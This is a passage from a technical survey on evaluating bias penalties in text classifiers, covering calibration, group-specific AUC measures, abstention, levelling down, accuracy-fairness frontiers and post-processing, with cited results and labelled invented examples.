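If the baseline's confidence is 0.95, a penalty that lowers it to 0.90 reduces validation loss by 0.021, and one that lowers it to 0.70 raises the loss by about 0.096. Neither penalty changes any of the classifier's decisions. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores described earlier, lowers confidence by design, and a loss-gap penalty can lower it for the better-served group.

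The last column comes from splitting cross-entropy into calibration error and refinement error, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) does to study training. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions with a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Calibration error is how much the loss would fall if every probability were replaced with the matching true frequency. Refinement error is the rest of the loss, and it depends on how well the model separates the categories. It is 0.325 in every row of the table.

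Temperature scaling is a common way to reduce calibration error. It divides all the model's scores by one number, T, before softmax, using the T that gives the lowest validation loss. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling would give all three classifiers in the table a loss of 0.325.

### Early stopping and the choice of λ

Many developers stop training when validation loss starts to rise. Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error often reach their minimum at different times. In their example, an image classifier, growing overconfidence raised the total loss while refinement error was still falling. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. This generally lowered the final test loss on three image datasets and on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples.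 They didn't test the method on text, and the results were less clear on smaller datasets.

Ordinary early stopping can make for an unequal comparison between a baseline and a model trained with a bias penalty. If the baseline becomes overconfident after two epochs and the penalty delays this until after four, the penalised model gets twice as much training. Some of the difference in accuracy would then come from the extra epochs.

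Choosing the penalty strength λ by validation loss can favour a less accurate model, because the loss also depends on how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose the baseline is right on 90% of texts with a confidence of 0.97, and a penalised model is right on 89% with a confidence of 0.90. Their losses are 0.378 and 0.347, so the developer would pick the penalised model, which makes more mistakes. After temperature scaling, the losses are 0.325 and 0.347, so the developer would pick the baseline. Berta and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression with an ordinary regulariser, where different regularisation strengths minimise calibration error and refinement error.

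### Loss curves from a hate speech classifier

Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab and plotted cross-entropy and the penalty separately during training. They trained three versions for 3,000 steps each, with ten seeds per version. The first had no penalty. The second had Kennedy and colleagues' word-importance penalty throughout, with λ = 0.1. The third had a similar penalty only for the middle 1,000 steps, applied to words the model had relied on too much in the first 1,000.

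With the constant penalty, cross-entropy ended near the level of ordinary training. In the staged version it jumped when the penalty began, recovered, and fell further once the penalty was gone, ending lowest of the three. But these are training losses, and the results on the test set were different:

| Training | Accuracy | F1, hateful posts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.96 | 48.59 | 41.47 | 59.17 |
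| Constant penalty | 86.85 | 44.88 | 37.85 | 55.83 |
| Staged penalty | 89.06 | 48.02 | 45.08 | 52.53 |

The drop in F1 of 3.7 points under the constant penalty was not predictable from the training curves and is too large to attribute to random seeds. Kennedy and colleagues had reported a small gain with the same λ, though their test set had a much larger share of hateful posts, and Cai and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

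The staged model has the highest accuracy and the ordinary one has the highest F1. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 264 of the 2,755 test posts are hateful. A program that never flagged anything would be 90.4% accurate, more than any of the three models.

Curves of validation cross-entropy under a bias penalty are hard to find for text classifiers. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest, but it uses tabular data. It tracks accuracy and group gaps on ten real tasks during training with an adversarial penalty. At λ = 0.7, accuracy ended close to that of a matched model without the penalty, and the gaps were smaller throughout. These curves show when a gap closes, but the model's predicted probabilities could get worse without changing them.

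### Accuracy, F1 and AUC when one label is rare

An invented test set shows how much the usual measures can conflict. It has 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, about the same share as in Civil Comments. Compared with the baseline, penalised model A flags fewer comments and penalised model B flags more.

| | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1, toxic | Macro-F1 |
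|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 47.9 |
| Baseline | 48 | 24 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 80.1 |
| Model A | 32 | 8 | 94.4 | 69.6 | 53.3 | 75.2 |
| Model B | 64 | 80 | 90.4 | 85.7 | 57.1 | 75.9 |

Model A loses no accuracy, but it loses 4.9 points of macro-F1 and 9.1 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). Model B loses 4 points of accuracy but gains 7 points of balanced accuracy. Micro-F1 isn't in the table because here it equals accuracy.

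The measures give different results because they weight mistakes differently. Accuracy counts a missed toxic comment and a wrongly flagged harmless one equally. Balanced accuracy gives the missed comment 11.5 times as much weight, because there are 11.5 times as many harmless comments as toxic ones. A developer can instead choose the weight directly. If a missed toxic comment does w times as much harm as a wrong flag, the total harm is 32w + 24 units for the baseline and 16w + 80 for model B, so model B is better if w is above 3.5.

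With many categories, the choice between micro-F1 and macro-F1 can matter a lot, as it did on Bias in Bios. Weighted F1 can also be high even when a classifier does poorly on a rare class, because the large classes get most of the weight. Attanasio and colleagues therefore report both weighted F1 and F1 for hateful tweets alone.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The baseline, model A and model B could be the same model with different thresholds, and their AUCs would then be identical. If a penalty lowers F1 but not AUC, it may only have shifted the scores, so the developer should choose a new threshold for each model on validation data before concluding that the penalty made the model worse.

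But AUC is a poor guide to how many flags are wrong. Of the 144 comments that model B flags, only 44% are toxic. If half of all comments were toxic, and the model still flagged the same share of toxic comments and the same share of non-toxic ones, 90% of its flags would be right, but its AUC would be the same.

### AUC for one group at a time

Overall AUC can hide how a classifier performs on comments about a small group, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* defines three versions of AUC that each use only part of the test set. "Background" comments are those that don't mention the group.

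| Measure | Comments it compares | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments about the group | The model can't tell them apart |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and harmless comments about the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so the model will wrongly flag them |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and toxic comments about the group | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so the model will miss them |

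Suppose a model scores toxic background comments 0.6 and harmless ones 0.1, but scores toxic comments about a group 0.95 and harmless ones 0.7. Subgroup AUC is a perfect 1 because the model ranks toxic comments about the group above harmless ones. BPSN AUC is 0 because every harmless comment about the group scores above every toxic background comment, so no single threshold separates toxic from harmless comments in both sets.

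If the group's harmless comments scored 0.4 instead, all three AUCs would be 1 and a threshold of 0.5 would make no mistakes, although the group's scores would still be higher. The average equality gap detects this kind of shift. For toxic comments it is:

average equality gap = 1/2 − P(random toxic background comment scores higher than random toxic comment about the group)

This measure runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when neither set tends to score higher. A second version does the same for harmless comments. None of the five measures detects that a group's scores are more spread out if the average is the same and the scores don't overlap with those of the wrong class.

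On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It scored abusive sentences about gay people above harmless ones about them almost every time, but it often scored those harmless sentences above abuse that didn't mention gay people. In the sixth version, BPSN AUC was 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones.

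To get one number for all groups, *HateXplain* (2020) uses a generalised mean of the groups' AUCs:

M = ((1/N) Σ mₛᵖ)^(1/p)

Here mₛ is the AUC for group s and N is the number of groups. A negative p gives low AUCs more weight. With AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75, the ordinary mean is 0.88 and the mean with p = −5 is 0.85.

A better BPSN AUC doesn't always mean fewer wrong flags. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments in three ways: ordinary training, reweighting by group size, and Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. Neither alternative adds a penalty, but both change how much each group counts, as a loss-gap penalty does. These are the results for comments that mention white people:

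| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error rate above background (points) | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Reweighting lowered the average score of the harmless comments from 0.214 to 0.129, which explains the better BPSN AUC. But it also raised the share of them scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%, so a site that automatically removed comments above that level would have removed far more harmless ones. Overall AUC fell only from 0.940 to 0.926. Surana doesn't report repeated runs, and the test set has just 276 comments about white people, so small differences in the table mean little, but the increase in harmless comments scoring above 0.9 is large.

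### Calibration within groups

Surana also measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups predictions into bins by probability and is the average absolute difference between mean predicted probability and actual frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. The ordinary model's ECE was 0.013 overall but between 0.039 and 0.144 for comments about the eight groups tested. A score of 0.85 therefore corresponded to a different actual frequency for those comments than for comments overall.

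Reweighting increased the difference in ECE between comments about white people and the background from 0.077 to 0.232. Group DRO removed any clear difference between groups, but only because calibration became poor everywhere, with an ECE of 0.118 even on the background. Temperature scaling gave T = 1 for all three models, which changed nothing. A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between groups, which limits how far temperature scaling can make two models' losses comparable.

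Like a group gap, ECE is too high on average when a group is small. The highest value, 0.144, is for comments about Jewish people. The test set had 83 of these comments, so some of that value is probably noise. Group size can't explain the change from 0.077 to 0.232, because both models scored the same comments.

### When the model can pass a text to a person

Many systems use selective classification, in which the classifier abstains on uncertain texts and sends them to a human moderator. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 texts, and each sends a moderator the 200 texts it is least sure of. If those 200 include 80 of the first model's 100 mistakes, it makes 20 mistakes on the other 800, an error rate of 2.5%. If they include only 40 of the second model's 100 mistakes, it makes 60 on the other 800, an error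 rate of 7.5%.

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, tested whether reducing bias damages a classifier's ability to abstain on uncertain texts. They fine-tuned all of BERT on nine common occupations from Bias in Bios and averaged the results over five seeds. They scored abstention by the area under a curve of error rate against the share of texts the model keeps, where lower is better. The methods they tested include Shen and colleagues' class-by-class loss-gap penalty. The balanced test set has equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, but it is smaller, so the areas are comparable only within a column.

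| Method | Accuracy, original mix | Area, original mix | Accuracy, balanced | Area, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 89.7 | 369 | 89.1 | 285 |
| Loss-gap penalty | 89.0 | 525 | 88.7 | 396 |
| Adversarial penalty | 89.4 | 408 | 89.3 | 297 |
| Reweighting | 89.5 | 377 | 89.2 | 284 |

With the original mix, the loss-gap penalty reduced accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms and made abstention 42% worse. These figures use the researchers' best general method of estimating confidence. With the simplest method, which uses the highest probability as the confidence estimate, abstention was 72% worse. The paper's text gives 1.5% and 34% instead of the first two figures, which doesn't match its table.

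Balancing the test set barely changed the result for the loss-gap penalty, but it removed most or all of the harm the other two methods caused. The test mix mattered more on Moji, where every method made abstention worse on the skewed mix but most improved it on balanced data.

The loss-gap result probably occurs because the penalty can equalise losses by lowering the model's confidence in its correct predictions about the better-served group, which makes them look as doubtful as mistakes. Abstaining also changed which model was fairest. Without abstention, the loss-gap model was about as fair as the other debiased models on the balanced biographies, but once the models abstained on more than about 15% of texts, it was less fair than even the ordinary model.

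Abstention may also help some groups much less than others. When Surana's ordinary model classified only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Its error rate on comments about white people never fell below 14%, however many comments it abstained on. With Group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the model abstained more.

Low confidence is a poor way to find biased predictions, because they are often confident ones. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) corrected only some of a finished model's predictions. They selected these either by low confidence or by how much the correction would change the predicted probabilities. On the balanced Moji data, accuracy was about 74% either way. The fairness score, which is 100 when true positive rates are equal,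 was 77.0 when they selected by low confidence and 87.5 when they selected by the change in probabilities.

### Who bears the cost

An average score doesn't show which group the extra mistakes affect. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, measured the true positive rates of women and men separately. They trained logistic regression classifiers on Bias in Bios, five times for each of four methods. One method adjusts the finished predictions to equalise true positive rates, one removes directions that predict gender from the representations, one adds copies of biographies with the gender swapped, and one trains a separate classifier for each gender. None of the four adds a penalty to the loss.

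| Method | Accuracy | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Gap across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 80.58 | 78.70 | 15.65 |
| Adjusted predictions | 72.81 | 73.35 | 71.41 | 11.98 |
| Gender directions removed | 78.14 | 78.90 | 76.77 | 12.11 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 79.79 | 80.56 | 78.51 | 14.15 |
| Separate classifiers | 79.87 | 80.57 | 78.67 | 15.61 |

Every rate for women and men fell, including the rate for whichever group had been worse off, though the last two methods lowered them by less than 0.2 points, too little to count as harm. Adjusting the predictions lowered both groups' rates by about 7 points. Most of that drop was avoidable, since removing gender directions narrowed the gap almost as much with a drop of about 2 points. Adjusting the predictions also widened the gap in 39% of occupations.

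Zhu and colleagues propose that a method should leave the worse-served group no worse off than before and shrink the gap substantially. No method met both conditions in more than half of the occupations. Separate classifiers met both conditions most often, although they hardly changed anything. Zhu and colleagues describe this as an entry test and accept that passing it isn't enough.

When a gap closes because the better-served group gets worse, philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the usual measures of fairness encourage it. Suppose a classifier looks for qualified candidates, and there are 100 in each of two groups:

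| | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Candidates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Levelled up | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Met in the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Levelled down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

The gap alone doesn't distinguish the last three rows. Training tends towards the middle row or below, because the groups' rates can be equal at any value, and minimising the task loss favours the value that raises that loss least. As with the ideal thresholds described earlier, this means changing the least certain predictions in both groups. Levelling up means changing more confident predictions about group B, which lowers accuracy more.

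Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, both of which use tabular data. In the results they show, the gap between groups closed partly because the better-served group's rate fell. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

Their objection applies only where the better-served group's loss doesn't help the other group. A recruiter who can contact just 100 people has to contact fewer men to contact more women. A comment filter has no such limit, so wrongly removing more comments about one group doesn't protect comments about another. For cases like the filter, they suggest requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as finding 85% of qualified candidates, instead of a maximum gap between groups. But if one group is much harder to classify, reaching the minimum could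 mean accepting many unqualified candidates from it.

By the rough estimate given earlier, Shen and colleagues' penalty on Moji seems to have lowered accuracy on happy tweets in African American English and sad tweets in Standard American English, and raised it by more on the other two combinations. With equal numbers of all four, average accuracy rose for both dialects.

Training without a penalty also distributes errors unequally. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object that researchers who write about the "cost of fairness" treat fairness as what needs defending, when they could equally write about the cost of accuracy. On Moji, one such cost is the baseline's low accuracy on tweets that break the training pattern. Reporting each group's error rates for both the baseline and the penalised model shows both kinds of cost.

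### What to report for each use

For any use, researchers should publish four counts per group for both models: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Readers can then calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and all three definitions of equal treatment for themselves. Cross-entropy, AUC and calibration need the models' scores, so the most suitable additions depend on what the classifier does:

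| Use | Main measure | Measures for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Removing comments automatically | Precision and recall for toxic comments at the threshold in use | False positive and true positive rates at that threshold, and the share of harmless comments with very high scores |
| Ranking comments for moderators | AUC, and precision among the comments they have time to read | Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC |
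| Passing uncertain texts to people | Error rate at the share of texts the model will keep | The same error rate |
| Matching people to occupations | Accuracy and macro-F1 | True positive rate in each occupation, not only the gap |
| Supplying probabilities to another system | Plain cross-entropy before and after temperature scaling | Calibration error, with the number of texts |
| Choosing when to stop training | Plain validation cross-entropy after temperature scaling | Error rates, to catch a group that gets worse |

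## Comparing models at the same level of bias

In Shen and colleagues' experiments on Bias in Bios, reweighting the training data reduced accuracy more than their class-by-class penalty did, but it also removed more of the gap. This doesn't show which method is better, because we don't know how accurate the penalised model would have been with a λ large enough to reduce its gap to the same level. Accuracy and bias both vary with λ, so researchers need several models per method before they can compare accuracy at the same gap.

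### Sweeping the penalty strength

In a sweep, researchers train a model for each of several values of λ, usually spaced by a constant factor because the useful range can be very wide. These are invented results:

| λ | Validation accuracy (%) | Validation gap | Test accuracy (%) | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0 | 20 | 85.5 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 85.8 | 15 | 85.2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 84.5 | 13 | 84.6 | 10 |
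| 1 | 84.9 | 9 | 84.1 | 11 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 5 | 81.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 71.0 | 6 | 70.4 | 5 |

The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and bias. On the validation data, λ = 1 is more accurate than λ = 0.3 and has a smaller gap, and λ = 3 does better than λ = 10 on both measures, so the frontier excludes λ = 0.3 and λ = 10. The researchers then report the test results for the other four models. On the test data, λ = 0.3 happens to beat λ = 1, but putting it back would mean choosing a model by its luck on the test set. A frontier drawn on test data includes every model that got lucky there, so it overstates the performance a developer can expect. The overstatement grows as the researchers try more values of λ.

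The researchers could compare this penalty with another method at a gap of 8 points by interpolating between the test results for λ = 1 and λ = 3, which gives about 82.7%. Training another model with a λ between 1 and 3 would be more reliable.

A sweep can also miss useful models. Suppose training could produce three models, with errors of 10%, 14% and 16% and gaps of 20, 12 and 2 points, and suppose for simplicity that the total loss is the error plus λ times the gap. The model with 10% error has the lowest total when λ is below 1/3, and the model with 16% error has the lowest total when λ is above 1/3. No value of λ selects the model with 14% error, although neither of the others has both a lower error and a smaller gap. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, give this as a reason not to rely on a weighted sum. In their method,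 the developer specifies a ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss. Training first lowers whichever loss is too high for that ratio, then searches for steps that lower both losses while keeping them close to the ratio.

Gupta and colleagues found the whole frontier another way, by training a single network that can produce a toxic speech classifier for any requested trade-off. They argue that the people responsible for a system may not know which trade-off they want until they have seen how it performs at several. As they moved the emphasis from overall accuracy to balanced accuracy, the false positive rate for tweets in African American English fell, and so did overall accuracy. The trade-offs are guaranteed to be optimal only on the training data, so Gupta and colleagues also plotted the test results over the learned frontier.

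### Turning a curve into one number

The accuracy-bias frontiers of two methods often cross, so each method is more accurate at some levels of bias. To rank one method above the other overall, researchers have to combine accuracy and bias into one score.

The simplest such score is the distance to the optimum. It treats accuracy and fairness as coordinates and measures how far a model is from an ideal point, usually 100 on both:

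distance = √((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²)

Fairness here is 100 minus the group gap. One model in *Fair Enough* has an accuracy of 81.4 and a fairness of 62.4, so its distance from the ideal point of 100 on both is √(18.6² + 37.6²), or 41.9. A model that is better on both has a smaller distance, so the closest model is always on the frontier. But the formula gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of fairness, and the distance depends on the ideal point. Han and colleagues point out that the best accuracy any model reached, about 82%, is also a sensible choice for the ideal accuracy. Using it can change which model is closest. One of their adversarial models has an accuracy of 69.7 and a fairness of 78.8, and another has 64.6 and 83.7. The more accurate model is closer when the ideal accuracy is 100% (distances of about 37 and 39), but the fairer model is closer when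 it is 82% (24.5 and 23.8).

To score a whole trade-off frontier instead of one model, researchers plot the best accuracy at each level of fairness and measure the area under the curve. They can leave out regions that nobody would accept, such as accuracies below 50%.

Hypervolume is similar, but it measures the area between the frontier and a chosen worst point, or the volume if there are three or more objectives. The choice of worst point can greatly change how much a model adds to the hypervolume. Suppose a researcher adds a nearly useless model, with 72% accuracy and a gap of 1 point, to the four test results from the sweep above. It extends the frontier from a gap of 6 to a gap of 1. The new model adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the hypervolume if the worst point has an accuracy of 70%, but 5 × 22 = 110 if the worst point has an accuracy of 50%.

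### Four methods, each of them the best

Papers usually report one model per method, but researchers choose that model in different ways. Some take the model with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy, and some pick one by looking at the curve. Others take the fairest model whose accuracy stays above some limit, the most accurate model that is fair enough, or the model closest to the optimum.

Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on Bias in Bios, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. One of their methods, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), repeatedly removes from the text's representation the directions that predict the group. The other three are adversarial: a standard adversary, a set of several different adversaries, and the adversary that also receives the true label. They chose a model for each method on validation data under seven rules, and measured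 its distance to the optimum on test data, where lower is better:

| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | Standard adversary | Several adversaries | Adversary with true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Most accurate | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Most accurate with fairness up by 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Most accurate with fairness up by 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
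| Fairest | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Fairest with accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Fairest with accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the four methods wins under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best just by choosing the rule. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Under the smallest-distance rule, the winning method's scores had standard deviations across runs of 7.7 points for fairness and 4.9 points for accuracy.

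Choosing the fairest model is a particularly bad rule. For INLP, it selected a model with a perfect fairness score and an accuracy of 29.8%, about what a classifier would get by labelling everyone a professor. Such a classifier has no gap in true positive rates between groups, because in every group its rate is 100% for professors and 0% for all other occupations.

When a rule sets a fairness target, a developer with a small validation set may choose a stronger penalty than necessary and lose accuracy as a result. Measured gaps between groups tend to be too large when the groups are small, which makes a model look less fair than it is. This probably explains much of why INLP's most accurate model had a fairness of 54.4 on the validation data and 62.4 on the test data, since the validation set was less than half the size of the test set.

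Comparing methods by the area under the curve doesn't require choosing a model. The method with several adversaries ranks first with 44.5, just ahead of the adversary with the true label at 44.0, and INLP ranks last with 39.8.

### What a combined score hides

A method can have a better combined score for accuracy and bias and still be a poor choice at the level of bias a developer wants. Du and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses, which is the same as a bias penalty. They tested both on five medical occupations from Bias in Bios, with six trade-off settings and four seeds. Their method had a better hypervolume, the combined score, at 0.54 against 0.29 for the weighted sum. But at a bias gap of about 7.4, the weighted sum had an accuracy of 90.6% and their method 83.4%.

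Part of the explanation is that they calculated hypervolume from the two losses, not from accuracy and the group gap. Their method also covered a wider range of gaps, reaching 4.3 at 75.8% accuracy, while the weighted sum never got below 7.4. This makes their method the better choice for a developer who needs a gap under 5, but not for one who can accept 7.4.

On Jigsaw comments about race, the new method's wider range was more useful. With the weighted sum, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 50.8% and the gap from 5.1 to 0.1 between two neighbouring settings. About half the training comments were toxic, so the less accurate model was hardly better than guessing. The new method produced models with gaps between 2.6 and 7.9 and accuracies between 70% and 73%. Trying more closely spaced settings of the weighted sum might have produced such models too.

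Averages over a whole dataset also hide levelling down. In a small case study, Du and colleagues tested two of their models on 10 biographies of men and 10 of women per occupation, and repeated this three times. The model trained to favour accuracy recognised 50% of the male surgeons and 40% of the female ones, while the model trained to favour fairness recognised 10% of each.

Hypervolume is determined by a method's best models, so bad ones don't lower it. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) therefore adds an inverted hypervolume, measured from the corner of the plot with the highest accuracy and least bias. A low value means that few settings give poor results. On a dataset of faces, a training-time method called FairBiNN had a better hypervolume than threshold adjustment (0.888 against 0.820) but a worse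 inverted hypervolume (0.258 against 0.156). A developer who can train many models and discard the bad ones may prefer FairBiNN, but someone who has to rely on the first setting they pick would be safer with threshold adjustment.

### The avoidable part of the cost

Comparing models at the same gap makes it possible to separate the loss that no method could avoid from the loss that a particular method causes. Call a model's shortfall the difference between its accuracy and the best possible accuracy under the same limit on the gap. For the baseline there is no limit. Then:

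accuracy cost = unavoidable loss + (penalised model's shortfall − baseline's shortfall)

In the earlier example with a group that is harder to classify, the unavoidable loss was 4 points. The baseline's shortfall was 9 points and the penalised model's was 3, so the cost was 4 + (3 − 9) = −2 points.

Researchers rarely know the best accuracy possible at a given gap, but they can use a substitute, which is the baseline's accuracy after its decision thresholds are adjusted until its gap matches the penalised model's. Suppose accuracy is 85% for the baseline, 83% for the adjusted baseline and 82% for the penalised model. The penalised model loses 3 points, 1 more than the baseline loses when its thresholds are adjusted. Another method might lose less than threshold adjustment does, so some of the other 2 points may be avoidable too. If the penalised model's accuracy were 84% instead, it would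 be 1 point more accurate than the adjusted baseline.

The excess can matter in court because, as Wilms and Heitz note, one question in a discrimination case is whether the decision-maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. They show that an estimate of how the probabilities are distributed within each group is enough to locate the best possible frontier for yes-or-no decisions, without building a fair classifier. Those probabilities still have to be accurate, which is also a difficulty with Sharma and colleagues' method.

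### Post-processing and unprocessing

Adjusting thresholds is a form of post-processing, which changes how a trained model's scores become decisions without changing the model. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Suppose at a false positive rate of 10%, the model can recognise 90% of the toxic comments in group A but only 70% in group B. To make the true positive rates exactly equal at that false positive rate, the developer has to lower A's to 70%, for example by ignoring some of the model's flags in group A at random. If the developer allows a gap of 5 points, A's rate can stay at 75%.

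*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that earlier comparisons treated post-processing unfairly. Researchers usually made it equalise error rates exactly, while rival methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. Researchers also often applied post-processing to a weaker underlying model than the rival method used.

Their remedy for the second problem is unprocessing. They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap. The result shows how accurate the model's scores can be with no limit on the gap. Suppose a penalised model has 84% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, and a separate baseline has 85% but falls to 82% when post-processed to the same gap. The penalty seems to be 2 points better than post-processing. But if unprocessing raises the penalised model to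 87%, its scores were already better than the baseline's. The penalised model should instead be compared with its own scores post-processed to a gap of 5 points, which might give 84.5%.

The full procedure on each dataset was as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data. These covered 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (including none), with 50 random settings for each.
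2. Unprocess all of them on the validation data.
3. Select the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, paying no attention to fairness.
4. Post-process that one model on the validation data for a series of limits on the equalised odds gap, in steps of 0.01. Cruz and Hardt solve this as a linear program, which takes seconds.
5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

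The comparison covered 11,000 models across 11 experiments on six datasets of census and medical survey records. In every experiment, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of bias, within 95% confidence intervals.

Fairness methods can still be useful in training. In three of the five main census tasks, the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time is one possible reason for the higher accuracy, since some of the methods took more than ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

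The theory of group-specific thresholds predicts this result when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, as the scores of gradient-boosted trees probably are on large tables of census data. Researchers have constructed cases where post-processing is far from optimal, but no such case appeared among the 11,000 models.

The experiments included no text, and the method requires the developer to know each person's group at prediction time.

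### Post-processing text classifiers

The theory fits fine-tuned text classifiers less well. Baldini and colleagues found that their toxicity models scored nearly every comment close to 0 or 1, which suggests overconfidence. Such scores are a poor guide to which decisions could be changed with the least loss of accuracy.

Post-processing still worked well on their larger dataset. They transformed the scores to meet a fairness limit, then tried different thresholds on the transformed scores. With BERT on Jigsaw, the equalised odds gap for comments that mention religion fell from 0.18 to 0.08. They describe the trade-off as roughly halving the gap for a 2% loss of accuracy. The gap for comments about Muslims also fell, from 0.20 to 0.11, although they adjusted only for religion as a whole. The adjustment took only a minute or two.

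The methods worked less well on HateXplain. One that equalises error rates as far as possible reduced the gap a lot, but balanced accuracy sometimes fell by more than six points. The gentler method reduced the gap less, and some of its improvements on the validation data disappeared on the test data. This is probably noise, because only 468 test posts mention religion, compared with 3,316 test comments in Jigsaw. Baldini and colleagues didn't train any models with a bias penalty, so their results don't show whether penalties work better than these methods.

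Zhu and colleagues found that post-processing the predictions on Bias in Bios lowered accuracy much more than removing gender directions did. However, this may be the same unfair comparison that Cruz and Hardt describe, because the post-processing aimed for equal true positive rates. The task also has 28 categories, and Sakata and Fukuchi point out that simple thresholds are no longer optimal with more than two categories.

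Their own method is meant to combine training and post-processing. A company that has to meet stricter rules after launch would need to retrain a penalised model with a new λ, but could just move the thresholds of a post-processed one. They therefore train the model so its probabilities cluster near the thresholds that give the smallest gap. Slightly loosening the limit on the gap then recovers many correct decisions.

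They tested this on two image datasets and two tabular ones, but not on text, and measured bias by the demographic parity gap. The new method had a higher hypervolume than post-processing an ordinary network on all four datasets. On one set of face images the difference was large, 0.820 against 0.726. On the Adult census data it was 0.801 against 0.785, well within the variation between runs. These results fit Cruz and Hardt's finding for tabular data, and suggest that an ordinary network's scores are a weaker basis for post-processing on images. Whether the same is true of text is an open question, but a developer can check a given classifier in minutes by post-processing the baseline and comparing it with the penalised model at the same gap.

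### When the group is unknown at prediction time

The best argument for training-time penalties is that developers often can't apply group-specific thresholds. For example, Beutel and colleagues' classifier at Google didn't have the group labels these thresholds require when it ran, but training it with a penalty nearly equalised the groups' false positive rates.

The severity of the problem depends on what "group" means. A word list or a second classifier can often detect which group a comment mentions. But if the group is the writer's ethnicity, the developer would have to guess it from dialect. The guesses would sometimes be wrong, and many users would object to a system that made them.

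A penalised model can learn to use whatever the text reveals about a person's group, so it doesn't need an explicit guess. Wilms and Heitz describe a training-time method that ended up applying different thresholds to different groups without access to group membership. This weakens one common objection to post-processing, that it treats people with the same score differently because of their group, since a penalised model may do much the same thing less visibly.

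Whether the penalised model takes the group as an input also affects how to measure the excess cost. If it doesn't, comparing it with group-specific thresholds will exaggerate the excess, since some of the difference comes from missing information. A fairer baseline uses a single adjusted threshold for everyone, or thresholds that depend on a predicted group. Baldini and colleagues found that changing the single threshold alone sometimes gave a reasonable trade-off on Jigsaw but didn't help on HateXplain.

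### Uncertainty bands for a whole curve

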